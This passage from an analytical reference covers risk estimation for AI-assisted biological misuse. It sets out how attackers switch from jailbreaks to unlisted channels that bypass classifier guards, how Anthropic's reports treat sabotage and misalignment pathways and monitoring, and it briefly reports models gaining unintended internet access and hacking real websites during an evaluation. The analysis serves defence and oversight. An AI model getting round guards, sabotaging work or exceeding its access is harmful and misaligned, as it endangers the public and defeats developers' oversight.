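At first, a jailbreak takes 10 hours, and 82% of attackers persist. The developer improves its safeguards until a jailbreak takes 200 hours. If jailbreaks were the only channel, 2% would persist. But another channel, which the developer has not listed, takes 40 hours. Attackers move to it, and 45% persist.

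| Hours needed for a jailbreak | Share who persist, by the developer's estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 40 | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 14% | 45% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

Leaving out the other channel caused no error while jailbreaks were easy, because nobody needed that channel, but it did once the safeguards became good. By the end, the developer underestimated the share of persistent attackers by a factor of about 25, and everything it spent to increase the time a jailbreak takes from 40 hours to 200 had achieved nothing.

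Cautious inputs do not solve this problem. The developer might hire testers who work four times as fast as real attackers, so a jailbreak that takes the testers 200 hours would take an attacker 800. Attackers would still use the other channel, which takes them 40 hours.

The effect is smaller if few attackers know about the unlisted channel. If one in ten knows, about 6% of all attackers persist, and if half know, 23% do. Even 6% is more than three times the developer's estimate. The proportion who know may also rise as jailbreaks get harder, since more people will have a reason to look for another channel.

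The exponential curve may overstate how well the safeguards work. Under Righetti's rule that persistence halves with each doubling of effort, raising the time required from 10 hours to 200 would leave one in 20 of the attackers who would have spent 10 hours, whereas the exponential curve leaves about one in 45. At 1,000 hours, Righetti's rule leaves one in 100 and the exponential curve about two in a billion. He based the rule on efforts lasting months, so it may not hold for efforts of a few hours. But if a small group of attackers is extremely patient, delay alone will not stop them.

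### When channels compete and when they add up

Channels are substitutes when the same people could use any of them. A novice who cannot find a jailbreak might alter an open-weight model or buy a leaked key. The easiest channel determines the risk from such a person, and making any other channel harder has no effect. Attackers will consider the quality of the help as well as the time it takes, so an open model several months behind may be a good substitute for some tasks but not others.

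Risks add up when different people use different channels. A scientist who abuses an exemption and a state that steals a model's weights would probably not have used a public jailbreak, so blocking jailbreaks does not affect them. An analyst can therefore add their risks to the risk from novices. Righetti adds the risks from his three groups for the same reason. Within each group, he multiplies the probabilities of the steps, because an attacker has to get through every one.

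Many real cases are in between. Imagine two channels, each of which would work for 30% of the attackers who tried it. If both work for exactly the same people, 30% of attackers get help. If success with one has no bearing on success with the other, and everyone tries both, the figure is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

The combined figure reaches 60% only if no attacker could succeed through both channels. Adding the figures for the two channels therefore gives the highest it could be for a fixed group of attackers.

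Addition is much less cautious when used to predict a safeguard's effect. The bare pathway model in the first section of this reference gives each channel its own number of attempts and doesn't account for attackers who switch channels. In a year with ten attackers, eight might use jailbreaks and two an altered open model. If the developer blocks jailbreaks, an analyst who deletes the jailbreak term will predict two attempts. But if five of the eight switch to the open model, there will be seven attempts, and the safeguard will have prevented 30% of attempts instead of the predicted 80%.

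The safety case could allow for substitution if the developer measured a separate time curve for each channel and used the lowest. Testing already accounts for some substitution, because testers can try any method a novice could use, and a new kind of jailbreak counts against the safeguards even if no one had listed it. But testers cannot legally bribe an employee or steal a customer's key. Clymer and colleagues have specialists adjust for illegal ways around account bans, so the result still depends on the methods those specialists can imagine.

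### The case for using such models

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that a developer who chooses a cautious value for every input may raise false alarms. They consider their approach poorly suited to threats that need only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to respond. It also works less well where there are many routes to the same harm, since no set of test requests can represent them all. Righetti says that his key estimates are uncertain by orders of magnitude and that some of this uncertainty may never go away. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that limits in the data and in current evaluations also make it hard to establish credible baselines from which to measure what AI adds.

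Both works nevertheless defend rough numbers as better than none, and their best argument is that a model exposes its assumptions. A reader who rejects Righetti's figure for motivation can change it in an online version of his model and see how the result changes. Readers can tell that motivation accounts for nearly half of his increase only because he gave each factor separately.

Comparisons within a model can also be more reliable than its totals. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% a year without advanced AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Most of the unknown inputs affect both estimates equally, so the increase is less doubtful than the large overlap between the ranges might suggest. If there are ten times as many would-be attackers as he thinks, both estimates rise tenfold and their ratio stays at about seven. A policymaker could therefore trust his conclusion that advanced AI would multiply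 the risk from lone attackers while doubting both percentages.

An advantage of the narrow scope is that the claims can be tested. A laboratory trial can show whether an AI model helps another tenth of science graduates succeed, and testers can show whether a jailbreak takes 10 hours or 200. If the result contradicts the risk model, the author has to change a particular number. No comparable experiment could test the claim that an assistant adds no risk outside one pathway, although a single counterexample would refute it.

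## Estimating what a list of risks leaves out

Nuclear engineers have argued since the 1970s about causes of accidents that risk estimates leave out. In 1975 no commercial light-water reactor, the standard American type, had melted down, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not estimate the risk by counting meltdowns. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, instead based its estimate on the pathways that could lead to a meltdown.

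Rasmussen's team started with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether it works. They used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail. The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the executive summary, an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people roughly once in a million years, about as often as a falling meteorite would.

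The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and wanted the Commission to use it more. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group pointed out that nobody can prove a set of trees contains every route to an accident. An analyst can at best give reasonable assurance that the missing routes add little to the risk. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

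### What the accident record showed

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The 1975 study had analysed small leaks of this kind and found them important, but it had mostly modelled operators failing to act, not turning down a safety system that was working. A list of risks can therefore include a type of accident and still omit the way it happens.

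American reactors of this type had run for about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of even one meltdown in that time was about 2%. A single accident is weak evidence, so researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also examined the near misses. For each near miss between 1969 and 1979, they estimated the probability that it would have severely damaged the core, given the safety systems that still worked. They added up these probabilities and divided by the number of reactor-years. The result, published in 1982, was between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 a year, or 30 to 90 times the 1975 figure for meltdowns. The industry's own safety institute thought this was much too high.

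Near misses also revealed causes that the study had left out. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through the cables of many safety systems. Rasmussen's team added a brief assessment of fire before publication and judged that it contributed little to the overall risk. Later studies of individual plants often ranked fire among the main risks.

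By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. At the rate estimated in 1975, the expected number of meltdowns over that time was 0.7, but three major accidents had melted reactor cores. If the 1975 rate were right, the chance of that would be about 4%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1975 study had examined two American plants and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. Still, the record suggests that the estimate was too low.

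### Known omissions and unknown ones

The Commission's current guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers, uncertainty about its structure, and completeness uncertainty, which it divides into two types.

Some causes are known but not modelled. An analyst might leave out fire because the plant has no good fire model yet. The analyst then has to either show that including the cause would not change the decision, usually with a deliberately pessimistic calculation, or limit the decision to matters the cause does not affect.

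Other causes are unknown, so nobody can run a pessimistic calculation on them. For these, the Commission relies on safety margins, monitoring after a change, and defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, so that an unforeseen problem has to get through more than one.

For biological misuse, it would help to separate the risks a model knowingly leaves out from those no one has thought of. Righetti's model omits state programmes and stolen pathogens, but he names them, so someone could at least bound their contribution. An access route that no one has thought of needs different treatment. Claim C1 in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, that nothing outside the specified pathway adds risk, covers both kinds, so readers can't tell how much of it a developer could check.

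### Estimating the unseen from what has been seen once

Statistics offers some help with unknown types of event, provided that there is a record of similar events. The mathematician I. J. Good published one method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If *N* observations include *N*₁ that are the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is

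*N*₁ / *N*.

To see why, we can remove one observation from the record at random and check whether its type appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that observation was the only one of its type, which is true of *N*₁ of the *N* observations. The next observation is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the probability that its type is new is about *N*₁/*N*.

Suppose developers pooled their records and found 40 cases in which someone had reached a model without its classifier guard. If six of these cases were each the only one of their type, the chance that the next case would be of a new type is 6/40, or 15%.

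The method assumes that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of types. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the cases. Anthropic disclosed two failures involving its contractors in August: the missing filters and the leaked API key. If the analyst sorts them by cause, each is the only one of its type, and the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new type is 100%. Constantin notes that both happened on the same platforms, so sorting by location puts them in one type and lowers the estimate to zero. With 40 cases the sorting matters less, but the analyst should still choose the types before counting.

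Even a good estimate covers only how often unseen types of incident occur. The 15% of incidents they account for might be harmless or might include the worst one.

### How much a surprise should change expectations

Another tool estimates how often new channels will turn up. It treats discoveries as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at some constant average rate. The analyst doesn't know the rate and describes that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a shape α and a rate β. The expected number of discoveries a year is α/β. After *n* discoveries in *t* years, it becomes

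(α + *n*) / (β + *t*).

The chance of at least one discovery in the following year is 1 − (β/(β + 1))^α, using the updated α and β.

Suppose an analyst starts with α = 0.5 and β = 1, which is about as informative as observing half a discovery in one year. A more confident analyst starts with α = 5 and β = 10, which is like observing the discovery of five channels in ten years. Both expect 0.5 discoveries a year.

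| | Less confident analyst | More confident analyst |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 a year, 29% chance of one within a year | 0.50 a year, 38% |
| After a year with no discovery | 0.25 a year, 18% | 0.45 a year, 35% |
| After a year with one discovery | 0.75 a year, 46% | 0.55 a year, 41% |

One surprise raises the less confident analyst's expected rate by half and barely changes the other's. Classifier guards of this kind have existed only since 2025, so nobody has ten years of experience with how they fail, and an outside analyst should probably be closer to the left-hand column. On that view, Anthropic was right to treat its contractor gap as a sign of other gaps.

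These rates describe discoveries, which depend on how hard people look. Suppose the less confident analyst's company quadruples its auditing and finds one channel that year. At the old rate of 0.5 per unit of effort, it would have expected to find two, so the estimated rate falls to (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.3. If the company keeps up the same effort, it should expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 discoveries the next year, more than twice as many as before the increase. The expected count rises even though the company found fewer channels than the analyst's estimate implied. If a company stops looking, its count will fall without any improvement in safety.

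The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because closing a channel leaves one fewer to find and each new product or partner may create more.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe from the number of channels discovered each year, an analyst also needs the chance that someone with harmful intentions uses a channel before it closes and the chance that the help leads to a catastrophe. If those chances were 2% and 1%, which are invented values, then 0.75 channels a year would contribute a risk of 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.015% a year. Both values could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and counting channels doesn't help estimate them.

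The most serious difficulty is that people who want unguarded help will look for whatever the developer overlooked, whereas a pipe is no more likely to break because an engineer left it out of a fault tree. If the developer blocks jailbreaks, attackers have more reason to use other channels, and the mix of incident types in past records becomes a poor guide. Records also leave out anyone who used a channel and was never caught. Both problems are likely to make estimates based on past incidents too low.

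### The unknown in AI risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports address missing causes most openly in their analysis of AI models that act against their developers' wishes. That threat is very different from biological misuse, but the methods could apply to both.

The February report rates eight pathways by which a model might sabotage important work. In a short passage on "other pathways", it acknowledges that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. Anthropic claims only that the eight pathways, along with unlisted ones that have similar risk factors and are subject to similar mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

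This approach groups dangers by the defence that would stop them. An unlisted channel for biological misuse would count as covered if the attacker still had to send requests through a classifier guard or use a traceable account. A new way of disguising questions might therefore be covered, but a platform that doesn't run the guard would not be. This makes better use of a list, because it involves checking which defence each entry relies on and what would happen without it. But Anthropic offers no evidence for "vast majority", and the people who wrote the list also decide which unlisted dangers are similar to those on it.

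The same analysis lists the claims its conclusion depends on and a circumstance that could undermine each. One claim is that Anthropic has audited every widely deployed model, which would fail if staff put a newly fine-tuned version into broad use. A similar claim for biological misuse would be that the guard runs wherever unvetted people can use the strongest models. It would fail if the company opened a new route to the models without checking that the guard ran there. Someone can list that possibility without knowing which route will cause trouble, and in February doing so might have led staff to check the contractor platforms.

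The August report goes further and divides the risk from misalignment, its term for objectionable processing inside a model that could affect the output. As thezvi sets it out, the total for the listed pathways is

R = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent).

Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under narrower conditions. Each term is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

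Anthropic states its conclusions about these terms in words rather than numbers. It considers severe unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely because testing would probably have revealed it. It expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment but is less confident, since a fault that appears only in rare conditions is easier to miss. Both terms concern unknown faults that would cause harm along the eight known pathways. Anthropic covers other pathways with a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, so the formula does not estimate how much risk the list leaves out.

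thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. One of his objections applies directly to biological misuse. Anthropic thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He replies that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so Anthropic probably hasn't mitigated it either. The same is true of an unlisted channel. When a developer estimates how much of the harm its defences would stop, it has to assume that nobody has noticed the channel, and many defences don't work under that assumption. Account bans, for instance, require somebody to notice the account.

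He also suggests taking surprise into account. He writes that something that might exist without your knowing is very different from something you believe doesn't exist. An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak is an example of the first, since developers expect new ones and pay people to look for them. An example of the second is a guard that is off when everyone believes it is on, so nobody has a reason to check it.

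### Testing defences against threats nobody prepared for

thezvi's main criticism of the August list borrows an idea from machine learning. Researchers judge a model on a "held out test set", examples they kept out of its training, because good results on the training examples may only mean that it has memorised them. He argues that if a developer names eight threats and explains how it has dealt with each, this is evidence about unexpected threats only if the developer had not prepared for those eight in particular. Otherwise, the eight are unrepresentative.

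He is more sympathetic to lists for making weapons, where he thinks there may be a fixed set of bottlenecks that an analyst can count and check. That seems reasonable for the physical work, since biology and chemistry limit the ways to do it. Assuming a fixed set is less convincing for access to an AI model, because each new product, customer arrangement or contractor can create another route.

A developer could run a held-out test. One team would design safeguards from a partial list of channels, and a separate group would keep the other channels secret and later check how many of them the safeguards stop. If the safeguards stopped eight out of ten, the true share for channels of that sort could still be as low as about half, at the 95% confidence level. The result would probably also be too optimistic for channels nobody has imagined, because the test could only include ones that somebody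 had. It would still be better evidence than a list of threats the developer has already addressed.

### A residual number or a safety margin

To include unknown channels in an estimate, an analyst can assign them a share *u* of the true risk and divide the estimate for the listed channels by 1 − *u*. A share of 10% raises the total by about a tenth, 50% doubles it, and 90% multiplies it by ten, so the difference between 50% and 90% matters most. Experts could supply a range for *u*, though people tend to assign too little to "other" when the list is short.

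A safety margin lets a developer avoid stating a belief about *u*. The developer decides in advance to keep the risk from the listed channels below a fraction of the total it would accept. If that fraction is a third, the total will be acceptable as long as unlisted channels account for no more than two thirds of the true risk. In general, a margin of *k*, which limits listed risk to 1/*k* of the acceptable total, allows for an unlisted share of up to 1 − 1/*k*. Both approaches use the same arithmetic, but a margin set before the assessment is harder to adjust when the result is inconvenient.

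Anthropic did something similar in words in August. Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments about misalignment probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty. thezvi agrees that the uncertainty alone would justify "low". He adds that the total could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic rated one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low.

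### Defences that work whatever the channel

Some defences reduce the risk from unlisted channels without anyone having to estimate it. One is DNA order screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Screening happens after the AI model has given its help, so it applies whichever channel that help came through.

In an invented example comparing screening with a better guard, the listed channels carry a risk of 0.8% a year. The better guard would remove three quarters of that risk but none of the risk from unlisted channels. Screening would halve the risk from all channels.

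| Risk from unlisted channels | No new defence | Better guard | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The guard is better than screening only if unlisted channels carry a risk below 0.4%. Screening also has a more predictable effect, since it halves the risk in every row, while the guard removes between three eighths and three quarters of it.

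Screening DNA orders is independent of the AI channel, but it has gaps of its own. Some companies may not screen, a new design may resemble nothing on the list of dangerous sequences, and an attacker might obtain a pathogen without ordering DNA. An attacker helped by an AI model may also be better at finding these gaps. Later defences, such as monitoring for unusual outbreaks or stockpiling protective equipment, cover more of them but help only after a release.

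In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) urges governments to invest in society's resilience so that biological attacks are harder to carry out. The advice is sensible, though Anthropic's own costs would not rise much if governments followed it.

Within a developer's own systems, monitoring can play a similar role if it covers all traffic. The February sabotage analysis argues that catching even a small percentage of attempts may be enough, because staff will then search for the rest. For biological misuse, suppose monitoring has an independent 5% chance of detecting each dangerous request, and an attacker needs 60 answers. It will then detect at least one request about 95% of the time, however the attacker got in. Monitoring would help little against someone who needs only one answer, and not at all on a route where logging is off. The setting that turns off a guard should therefore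 never also turn off the record of what the guard would have blocked.

### Incident reports

Nuclear engineers learned from near misses about causes that their risk models had left out, because the record included whatever had gone wrong. Developers could use the same method if they reported failures of their safeguards, including harmless ones. For each failure, analysts would estimate the chance that it would have led to a catastrophe under slightly less lucky conditions. Ten failures a year across the industry, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, would imply a risk of about 0.1% a year from failures of this kind. The individual probabilities would be rough guesses, but the list of failures could include ones nobody had imagined beforehand.

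Reports also prompt other companies to look for similar incidents. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to disclose incidents continually. Some reports about biological misuse would have to stay confidential until the developer had closed the channel, and perhaps longer if other companies still had it open.

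The number of reports would be a bad measure of safety. A company that searches thoroughly and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither, so a regulator that punished high counts would soon receive fewer reports.

### Outside review

People outside a company may look in different places. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other methods. A METR staff member also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi at first thought this was fine, but he changed his mind after Anthropic's Opus model generated an objection during the editing of his commentary.

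The overlap between two searches can indicate how much both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If insiders know of ten weaknesses and an outsider finds six, including three the insiders already knew, then the insiders knew half of what the outsider found. They probably know about half of all the weaknesses, which would make about 20 in total. The two searches together have found 13, leaving about seven. This works only if the searches are independent. If both sides look first in the obvious places, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what remains too low.

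A reviewer who sees only the published text can find gaps in its argument but can learn little about gaps in the safeguards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, an internal review, and results from internal monitoring. A reviewer of biological safeguards would need more than documents to find a missing one, because the company's documents would describe it as running. Permission to send test requests through any route would be more useful.

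Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review that deals with choosing reviewers, their access and what the review should contain.

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code, which took 24 minutes. According to Constantin, the review criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review this quick can be repeated often, and it can compare a report with far more internal material than a person could read in the same time. But it isn't independent, since Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and decided what to publish. The review may also rely on the same assumptions as the documents, including that every guard is running.

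### The charge of false precision

Many people would object to putting any number on unknown channels. A figure such as 0.4% looks like a measurement even if it is a rough guess. Others may then quote it without the caveats, as happened with the meteorite comparison in 1975. A developer could also choose a number small enough to permit a release. Staff may feel they have dealt with the unknown channels once the table has a line for them.

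The usual reply is that leaving out unknown risks amounts to estimating them at zero, which is the least plausible estimate. This is right when a decision depends on comparing the total with a threshold. If a developer with a 1% risk limit releases a model because the risks from its listed channels add up to 0.8%, the developer has in effect assumed that unlisted channels add no more than 0.2%.

The reply is weaker when the decision has other protections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't quantify the risk from unknown causes, but it doesn't treat that risk as zero, because it requires safety margins and independent defences regardless of the calculated risk. A developer that did the same could reasonably leave its estimate incomplete and say so.

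It could also avoid choosing a value for *u* by reporting how large *u* would have to be to change the decision. If the estimate for the listed channels is R and the limit is T, the answer is

*u* = 1 − R/T.

If R is 0.8% and T is 1%, the release becomes unacceptable once unlisted channels account for more than a fifth of the true risk. If R is 0.1%, they would have to account for more than nine tenths. Few people could defend a precise figure for that share, but most could judge whether a fifth is plausible, and after the contractor gap it would be hard to rule out.
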